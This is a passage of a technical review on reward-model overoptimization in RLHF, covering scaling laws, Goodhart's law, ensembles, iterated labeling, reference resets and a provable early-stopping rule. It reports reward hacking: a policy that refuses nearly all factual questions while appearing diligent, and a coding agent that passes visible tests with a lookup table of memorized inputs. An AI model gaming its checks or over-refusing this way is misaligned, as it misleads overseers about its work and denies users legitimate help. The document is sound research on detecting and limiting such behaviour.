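| 40 | 2.82 | 1.66 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.09 | 0.79 | −1.51 |
| **Peak at** | **106 nats** | **20.1 nats** | **7.4 nats** |

Because $\beta$ is in the exponent, a modest error in it moves the predicted peak a long way. At 5 nats the three curves are still fairly close, and a developer with noisy measurements might not be able to tell them apart, but their peaks are at 7, 20 and 106 nats. The curve is also flat near its top, so stopping early loses little true reward. With $\beta = 0.4$, a run that stops at 10 nats gets 95 per cent of the greatest possible gain with half the KL divergence of the peak. A budget set from too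 low an estimate of $\beta$ can lose much more, because it lets the run continue past the peak.

The real coefficients varied smoothly with the size of the reward model. For PPO, one value of $\alpha$ worked for every size, and $\beta$ fell roughly logarithmically with parameter count, so true reward peaked later and higher with larger reward models. More comparison data also helped, though Aouad and colleagues point out that the experiments yielded no explicit law for this effect.

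### What the curves imply for a KL limit

Gao and colleagues attribute PPO's much greater use of KL to how the two methods search. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, whereas each PPO step starts from where the last one ended. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy score, though PPO begins with a larger gap between proxy and gold and then reaches a higher gold peak. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for how the proxy score grows, which makes it harder for a reviewer to use that score as the gauge instead of KL.

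Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less. If this held generally, a developer could use a small policy to find the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks, then apply it to a large policy, which would take less compute. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites the finding to support its choice of policy, but only two sizes were tested, and later experiments conflict with it.

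The KL penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score but not the true reward, so a penalized run could look better than an unpenalized one without being better. PPO's clipping, which limits each update, seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and Gao and colleagues write that they don't know why.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts don't follow them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a passage about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

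### Why the curve turns down

Gao and colleagues interpret their results through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this can happen.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise. Picking high scores then partly picks lucky noise. If both parts are normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response is

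$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \left(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[\hat{X}]\right)\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

where $X$ is the true reward, $Z$ the noise and $\hat{X} = X + Z$ the proxy. With equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. The gain is disappointing but it is still a gain, and a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true reward. Noise of this kind can't produce a peak.

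*Extremal* Goodhart can make true reward fall. Optimization moves the responses away from the ones the reward model learned from, and the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds there, as with the 600-word answers about bank fees. Gao and colleagues think this causes most of the decline, and so accounts for most of the $\beta$ term. They think $\alpha$ is smaller than the slope of the proxy score because of regressional Goodhart. They also allow that noise with a different distribution could be responsible.

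In *causal* Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look like regressional Goodhart in their data.

*Adversarial* Goodhart means that the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues expected none of it in their experiments because the models weren't capable enough. They warn that their formulas may break down once models are capable of such manipulation, and they advise caution in extrapolating. A validator who applies a 2022 curve to a much more capable model is going against that advice.

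### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the reward model and train the policy on people's choices. They use the formula for the KL-penalized optimum in reverse. If the policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. The constant cancels when developers compare two responses to the same prompt, so they can adjust the policy until its probabilities predict which response people chose.

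In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of the KL penalty coefficient. They used GPT-4's preference rate in place of the gold score.

With all three methods, summary quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under a loose constraint, most runs of the largest model peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. IPO was the least prone to this decline. At a given penalty strength, the smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once, so policy size mattered here in a way it hadn't for Gao and colleagues. Neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at predicting people's choices was a good guide to the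 quality of its summaries, so a reviewer who saw only the training statistics could not have found the peak.

Gao's PPO formula fitted these curves with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The two formulas can agree around the peak and differ widely beyond it. For example, a best-of-n curve with the same peak as the example above, a gain of 1.79 at 20.1 nats, falls back to zero at 80 nats, where the PPO formula still gives 1.10. Both formulas eventually predict unlimited losses, which is impossible for a preference rate, so neither can be right far beyond the data.

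### Newer models: some curves fall and some flatten

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward rise and then fall. For example, a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues that identifies four possible patterns in true reward: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

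The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes different results from three recipes for training the Beam language model. Under the first recipe, held-out ratings peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Under the second, ratings levelled off early, and under the final recipe they rose throughout training.

The rise can also be very small. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a PPO policy won 50.8 per cent of comparisons against its initial model after 79 steps, but 46.8 per cent after 158 steps.

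In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories. Their proxies were language models that compared two stories and picked the better one, and a judge with 32 billion parameters served as the gold reference. One proxy wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and training had raised its agreement with the gold judge from about 60 to 83 per cent. A policy trained against this proxy peaked at an Elo rating (a score calculated from pairwise comparisons) of 803 and finished at 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold judge would prefer the peak policy's stories to the final policy's about 85 per cent of the time. A policy trained against the same proxy without the extra training finished higher, at 542, so the more accurate proxy was the better choice only if the developer stopped training the policy early enough.

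With these reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the run. This also fits poorly with Gao's result on policy size, although Raychev and colleagues measured the peaks in training steps, and the larger policy may have moved further per step. When the proxy gave a verdict without reasoning, larger policies did better. In a test of five penalty strengths with such a proxy, the weakest penalty gave the highest gold rating, so a tighter limit would have lowered quality. The researchers say their KL records are too heavily processed to support a safe threshold.

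In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of about 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families with a KL penalty, and used the average of two gold reward models as the gold score. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score levelled off. By the end, 41 to 66 per cent of the proxy gain had no matching gain in the gold score, but the gold score had fallen by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. The researchers attribute the plateau to the penalty. In one exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 in two runs with stronger penalties. This fits Gao's finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, but the evidence is thin because there was only one run at each of these settings.

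The plateau also hid a serious failure from any validator who saw only the average gold curve. Wang and colleagues asked the finished policies factual questions. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama model answered 35 per cent correctly and left 21 per cent unanswered. After training against a Llama proxy, it answered 2 per cent correctly and left 98 per cent unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. The proxy rewarded responses for appearing diligent, whether or not they were factually correct.

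Human ratings are available for very mild optimization. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, and calculated how average quality would change if high-scoring items became more likely. Near the start, the gain follows

$$\Delta = A\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}} + B\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

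which has the shape of Gao's best-of-n formula. The coefficient $A$ equals $\sqrt{2}$ times the correlation between proxy and human rating, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, the first term promises a gain of 0.22 standard deviations at 0.10 nats. A negative $B$ means that the gain is starting to level off, and Choi and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict a later fall. Their main tests of the formula stop at 0.10 nats and a few extend to 0.20, while even best-of-2 is normally at 0.19. When they trained a policy with DPO and scored it with a second reward model, it achieved about half the gain that an ideal policy would have at the same KL.

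### Coding agents

For coding agents, the proxy is often a set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features as often as they liked. Hidden tests combined the same features as a user would, so correct code would pass both sets. For a database, a visible test might check grouping rows or joining two tables, and a hidden one would do both in one query.

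The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search method. More rounds of revision didn't close the gap and often widened it in the worst tenth of results. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized test inputs, which looks much closer to adversarial Goodhart than anything in Gao's experiments.

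A growing gap isn't the same as overoptimization, because the hidden score can stall without falling. The search loop revised the agents' code after training, while their models stayed fixed, so a KL limit on training would have shown no change.

### What a gold reward model leaves out

A gold curve measures a proxy against the gold model, so it can't show where the gold model itself diverges from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work and give the example of a robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball because human judges rewarded the appearance. If the gold model also rewards appearances, its score can keep rising after real quality has begun to fall, and the measured peak will come after the true one.

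The proxy and the gold model may also share mistakes, which the results wouldn't count as errors. In Gao's experiments both were GPT-3 models, and the proxy learned entirely from the gold model's labels. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their gold scores with judges from an unrelated model family, which agreed on about 85 per cent of pairs. When Raychev and colleagues tried a different judge on one of their main comparisons, it agreed with the gold judge in 42 of 80 cases, barely better than chance. Their gold judge also gave a high rating to a policy that began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line.

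Some damage may not appear in any score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that too much training can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even without measurable reward hacking.

A developer can check the gold measure against human ratings. Beam's developers predicted from their automated ratings that the model would win 56.5 per cent of comparisons with a competitor, GLM 5.2, and its win rate with human raters was 56.3 per cent. The two figures agree closely, but they describe a finished model from the recipe that worked. A validator would learn more from human ratings of the failed recipe's checkpoints, before and after the collapse.

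## What moves the point at which true reward starts to fall?

A measured curve shows where true reward peaks for one reward model and one training method, but developers usually change at least one of them. They collect more comparisons, combine several reward models, gather new labels partway through training, or replace the reference model and continue training. Any of these changes can move the peak, so a KL budget from an earlier setup may be too strict or too loose for the current one. There is now a proposed formula for how the peak moves with the amount of comparison data.

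### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

Aouad and colleagues start from a simplified model of training with a large fixed collection of possible responses. The true reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, and the policy has to choose a relevant one. The developers have $M$ comparisons, each showing which of two responses is better, and they picked the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards or the prompt. The reference model chooses without regard to reward, so its average true reward is $\mu$.

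Under these assumptions, a policy with a KL budget of $K$ can improve on the reference model by at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ is the square-root bound again. The part with $M$ comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and contain no information about any others, so the others earn only $\mu$ on average. Of the responses in the comparisons, at most about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. A policy can do no better than pick the one with the highest true reward, and the best of $N$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean.

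The proof turns this into an inequality. Let $Z$ be the largest gain available among the relevant responses in the comparisons, or zero if none of them beats $\mu$. For any positive $t$, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ over those responses, where $R$ is a response's true reward. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

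Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ shows that the average of $Z$ is at most $\ln(1+2pM)/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This is the expression minimized in the proof of the square-root bound, with $\ln(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get near the cap. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once to get a complete ranking. The policy then draws up to $e^K$ of the relevant ones and keeps the highest-ranked. For large $K$ and $M$, this gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. A similar result holds when some labels are wrong, if developers rank each response by the share of its comparisons it wins.

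They conclude that $K$ should grow in line with $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget misses some improvement, and a larger one risks overoptimization. But the theory gives only a wide range for the budget. With $p = 0.01$ and $M = 100{,}000$, the cap corresponds to 7.6 nats and the construction to 1.5, and a validator would want a narrower range.

True reward also never falls in the theory. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the comparisons, so optimizing it harder can stop raising the average true reward but can't lower it. The decline comes from systematic errors that a trained reward model makes and this ideal proxy doesn't. The formula is therefore better read as an estimate of where further optimization stops being useful.

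### The test, and what it leaves open

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A separate language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total, and they trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. Each proxy then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reached. They repeated this with the KL-penalized optimum, approximated on the same 8,192 responses. They also tried noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones.

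The peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ in all ten settings, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) of about 0.95 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-$n$, the fits compare like this:

| Growth in line with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\ln M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but much weaker evidence for the square root. With noisy labels, $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish the two formulas in any of that proxy's four settings. The test favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

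Both the number of comparisons and the number of prompts changed along the curve. The researchers raised $M$ by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the proxy with the least data was trained on two prompts and the one with the most on 1,000. A developer who collects more labels on the same prompts might gain less. The evaluation responses also answered new prompts, and in the theoretical model, responses outside the comparisons offer no gain. The gains in the experiment therefore came from the reward models' ability to generalize, which the theory represents only loosely, through $p$. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed. On all four prompts that the researchers examined, low scores extended further from the average than high ones did.

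The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, and the advice about $K$ comes from the theory. Because $n$ was capped at 8,192, the best-of-$n$ runs stopped at about 8 nats and could not have shown a later peak. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policy by reinforcement learning or use human labels, and they list both as future work. PPO needs far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so $\ln(pM)$ can't be used as a number of nats for a PPO run.

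### What 500 times more data is worth

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\ln M$ from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40 per cent. Doubling the square root from its starting value would take $600^4$ comparisons, or about 130 billion. These figures leave out $p$. If only one response in a hundred is relevant, the theoretical cap rises by 84 per cent over the same range, but from a much lower starting value.

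The value of $p$ matters less for the budget itself, because multiplying $M$ by some factor adds the logarithm of that factor to $\ln(pM)$ whatever $p$ is. Twice the data supports 0.7 nats more, and 500 times the data supports 6.2 nats more. If a developer doubles the number of comparisons and asks the validator to double the KL budget, this formula supports the request only if the old budget was no more than about 0.7 nats.

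Gao and colleagues also varied the data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. The 2,000-comparison threshold may not be general, since they report that it contradicts some of their other internal findings, and the smooth fits start at 600 comparisons. They also suggest that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, however they reached that loss. If so, a reviewer could use held-out loss as a convenient check, but they call their evidence for this weak.

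### Using several reward models

If one reward model overrates a response, another may not, so an ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose five models score the polished wrong answer about the bank fee. Four give it 5 and one gives it −1, while all five give the correct answer 1. The wrong answer's average is 3.8, so it still ranks above the correct one. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score, −1, which puts the wrong answer below the correct one. Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance here is 5.76, so with a multiple of 0.5 the wrong answer scores 0.92, just below the correct answer's 1.

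Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested averaging, worst-case scoring and uncertainty-weighted scoring with ensembles of five reward models. They followed Gao's design, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-$n$ up to 12,500 draws, or a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, they found overoptimization only when they averaged the scores and the labels were noisy.

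Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced it but didn't remove it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times as large, which lowered the gold score significantly. In this setup, then, better scoring made a looser KL limit sufficient. A validator who approved the looser limit would also be relying on the ensemble, and would have to review the limit again if the developers went back to one reward model to save on computing.

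Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistakes. If all five reward models wrongly give a response a score of 5, every method of combining them returns 5. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles didn't stop because their members shared the same errors. Ensembles worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs (the initial training on large amounts of text) than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues' five reward models shared a pretrained model and the same comparisons, and differed only in the scoring layer's random starting values and the order of the data.

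*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate at which averaging more reward models reduces reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that adding correlated judges provides less information than adding the same number of independent ones. If every member's error has the same variance and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ members has an error variance of $\rho + (1-\rho)/k$ times that of one member. With a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60 per cent of a single member's, and no number of members can reduce it below 50 per cent.

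Using judges from different model families may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on school mathematics problems, with the average verdict of four models from different families as its reward. The policy's accuracy improved and then fell, while the ensemble's score kept rising. This was a demanding test, since one of the four judges was the policy itself and averaging is the least cautious way to combine scores. Still, agreement among judges doesn't prove that the reward is accurate. A reviewer would want to know what the judges have in common and how they score responses that people have already found bad.

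### Repeated rounds with fresh labels

Developers can also stop, collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them and continue. The new reward model has then seen the kind of response that the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if their PPO formula holds. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, they split the distance into $k$ rounds of $d/k$ each. Each round gains $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\ln(d/k))$, where $\beta$ is the fitted coefficient and not the KL penalty, and adding up the rounds gives

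$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

With $k$ rounds instead of one, the gain at a given distance $d$ is higher by $\beta d\ln k$. The peak, where the slope is zero, moves to $d = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, which is $k$ times the single-round distance and so $k^2$ times the KL divergence. In the earlier example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, four rounds would move the peak from 20 nats to 321 and raise the gain there from 1.79 standard deviations to 7.2.

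That last figure is hard to believe, and it shows how much the formula depends on its assumptions. Gao and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds and that the distances $d$ add up. They say the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, because the PPO formula breaks down at short distances. More rounds also don't help with the part of the error that lowers $\alpha$, such as independent noise in the proxy.

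*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested this directly and found a smaller benefit. It ran four rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters, and in each round a gold reward model provided new labels on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained at the end. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones.

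The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. In the most reliable version, the researchers retrained the original policy each round with the better reward model. When they continued from the latest policy, as Gao's formula assumes, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Fresh labels couldn't repair a policy that was already overoptimized, so a developer who plans several rounds still needs a stopping rule for the first one.

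The cap on what $M$ comparisons can achieve assumes that developers choose the pairs without any information about rewards. It doesn't cover comparisons of the latest policy's responses, because those responses already reflect earlier labels. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Resetting the reference model

In a reference reset, developers replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and continue training with the same reward, so they need no new labels. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) introduced resets to let training go further, because in long runs the KL penalty increasingly dominated the objective and the policy almost stopped changing. A reviewer should therefore treat a reset as a decision to allow more drift.

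Resets can nevertheless improve the true reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and used a gold reward model to compare the results with human-written summaries. A policy with 1 billion parameters won 78 per cent of comparisons with a reset every 200 steps, and 62 per cent with a fixed reference and a carefully tuned penalty. Two of the other three policies also improved, and the third stayed about the same. But on a set of general instructions, resets were slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for the smallest policy and slightly worse for the two larger ones.

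Ackermann and colleagues explain the gains by how steeply the reward changes around the policy. They argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the proxy, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the reward. When training continues after the reward has levelled off, the policy tends to move to a flatter region, and in their runs the reward model was more accurate there. They then replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on steepness, which beat both the KL penalty and resets for all three sizes of policy on the general instructions. In a mathematics task with a language model as judge, the policy answered 37.5 per cent of questions correctly before training and 2 per cent after training with no restraint. With a KL penalty the result was 55.5 per cent, and with the steepness penalty it was 67.8 per cent.

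If these results hold up, distance from the reference model is only one factor that determines where true reward peaks. But the theory behind the steepness penalty assumes continuous actions, while text is discrete, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could favour a region where the proxy is flat but wrong. A developer who replaced a KL limit with this penalty would have to justify the penalty separately.

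### Why a reviewer needs the cumulative drift

After a reset, the KL divergence in the training log starts again from zero, although the policy hasn't moved back. An appendix by Ackermann and colleagues shows what this does to the penalty. Each stage that reaches its optimum applies the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ once more, with $\beta$ again the KL penalty coefficient, so after $k$ stages the policy is

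$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference model. A single run with a penalty of $\beta/k$ would end at the same policy. Five stages at $\beta = 5$ are therefore equivalent to one run at $\beta = 1$, and the bank-fee example shows how different the two can look in a log:

| Stage at $\beta = 5$ | KL since last reset (nats) | KL from original model (nats) | Average true reward |
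|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.078 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.077 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 1.67 | −0.23 |

No stage moves the policy by more than about 0.1 nats, so all five would pass a limit of 0.11 nats per stage, although the true reward ends below zero. The stages sum to only 0.26 nats, which is far below the policy's actual KL from the original model. Gao's assumption that the square roots of the KLs add gives 1.15 nats, which is closer but still too low, so the reviewer needs a direct measurement against the original model.

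In practice the equivalence isn't exact. Ackermann and colleagues compared a run with resets to one with one-fifth of the penalty and no resets. After five resets the proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets. Lowering the penalty in steps while keeping the original reference recovered only part of the difference. So a reset may move the peak outward, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, and only a gold measure or human ratings can show whether it happened in a particular run.

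The drift also has no built-in end. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a policy with repeated resets converges to the optimum if each stage comes close enough to its own solution. The paper presents this as an advantage over a fixed reference, which holds the policy back, and it is one when the reward is accurate. With a flawed proxy, the policy converges to whatever the proxy overrates most. In the bank-fee example, the policy ends up giving the wrong answer every time, even though the penalty coefficient never changes.

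Developers can measure the cumulative drift only if they keep the original model's weights. The measurement takes little compute compared with training. The original should be the model that someone examined for the intended use, not a copy of the policy saved halfway through training.

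## When can early stopping be proved safe?

For a new training run, a validator would rather have a proven stopping point than one taken from an earlier run's curve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, so such a proof might help justify either limit. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that a stopping rule works without measuring true reward during the run. The rule needs one number in advance, a bound on how far the proxy and the true reward can disagree.

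### Policies as points in a polytope

The proof concerns Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Such a process has a list of states, a list of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each state:

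$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

These frequencies form a vector, so every policy is a point in space. The policy's expected reward is $\eta^\pi \cdot R$, the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action. A reward function is therefore a direction in the same space, and moving in that direction raises the reward at a constant rate.

The achievable points form a polytope, a flat-sided solid like a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state. It has faces because no frequency can be negative.

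With one prompt and three possible responses, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose response A is useless, B is correct and brief, and C is correct but padded. Their proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 3 and 2. Training starts from a policy that gives each response a third of the time, and it always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

| Point on the path | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
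|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Path reaches the edge | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At first the policy mostly moves probability away from A, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. Once A's probability reaches zero, the path has to turn and follow the edge of the triangle. The policy can then raise the proxy only by replacing B with C, which lowers the true reward. In a larger process the path meets many faces and turns at each one. Every turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely as training goes on.

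### The stopping rule

Let $R_1$ be the proxy, $R_0$ the true reward and $\theta$ the largest possible angle between them. Before measuring the angle, Karwowski and colleagues project both rewards onto the space that contains the polytope. This projection, written $M_\tau$, removes anything a change of policy can't affect, such as a constant added to every score. The two rewards rank all policies identically at 0 degrees, are unrelated at 90 degrees and are opposed at 180 degrees. In the triangle, the angle between the rewards is 38 degrees.

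Suppose an update moves the policy from $\pi_A$ to $\pi_B$. The true reward falls only if its direction is more than 90 degrees from the direction of the update. That angle can't exceed the angle between the proxy and the update, plus $\theta$. So if the update stays within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy's direction, no true reward within the bound can fall. If the update turns further than that, at least one of the permitted true rewards does fall. Writing the condition with cosines gives the theorem, in which $J_1$ is expected proxy reward. An update is safe for every permitted true reward exactly when

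$$\frac{J_1(\pi_B) - J_1(\pi_A)}{\|\eta^{\pi_B} - \eta^{\pi_A}\|} \;\ge\; \sin(\theta)\,\|M_\tau R_1\|$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. Developers check it at each update and stop before the first one that fails. In the triangle the threshold is 1.34. The path gains 2.16 per unit of distance before the edge and 0.71 along it, so the rule stops training at the edge, where true reward is highest. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, and anyone implementing the rule should follow the theorem.)

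The guarantee depends on $\theta$ being large enough. A developer who set it to 15 degrees in the triangle would get a threshold of 0.56 and train to the end, where the true reward is 2.00. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if $\theta$ is too small, the result can be as bad as having no rule. The paper states the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but above 90 degrees no update is safe, whatever the formula gives. A second, less important condition affects which checkpoint the rule picks. If the proxy gain per unit of distance only declines during training, the rule picks the checkpoint with the best worst-case true reward. Otherwise, it may stop at a worse one, but it still prevents a fall in true reward.

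Stopping can also give up true reward. If the proxy in the triangle had been perfect, a validator who allowed for 38 degrees of error would have stopped training at 2.60 when 3.00 was available. With both rewards scaled to length 1, the paper bounds the loss relative to the best policy $\pi_\star$:

$$J_0(\pi_\star) - J_0(\pi_n) \;\le\; \text{diameter}(\Omega) - \|\eta^{\pi_n} - \eta^{\pi_0}\|\cos\theta$$

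Here $J_0$ is expected true reward, $\Omega$ is the polytope, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_n$ are the first and last policies. The bound is loose. In the triangle, it allows a loss of 1.07, but the actual loss is 0.28 and the whole range of true reward is 1.39. The short proof also assumes that true reward grows by $\cos\theta$ per unit of distance along the whole path, but the guaranteed rate is lower after the first turn. A reviewer therefore shouldn't rely on the bound for a long run.

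### What the rule cost in experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff to avoid, trees, and processes with random transitions and up to 512 states. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in ten proportions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. Falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the policy gave less weight to the future. The number of states made no significant difference.

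Given the correct angle, the rule prevented every fall. It was expensive, though, as the results for one of the two training methods show:

| Environment | Mean true reward lost by stopping | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

In the worst cases in every environment, early stopping lost practically all of the reward. True reward would not have fallen in four cases out of five even without early stopping, so much of this loss was unnecessary. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential. A payments assistant might be such a case, but its developer would have to accept a much less useful model.

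### Where would a validator get theta?

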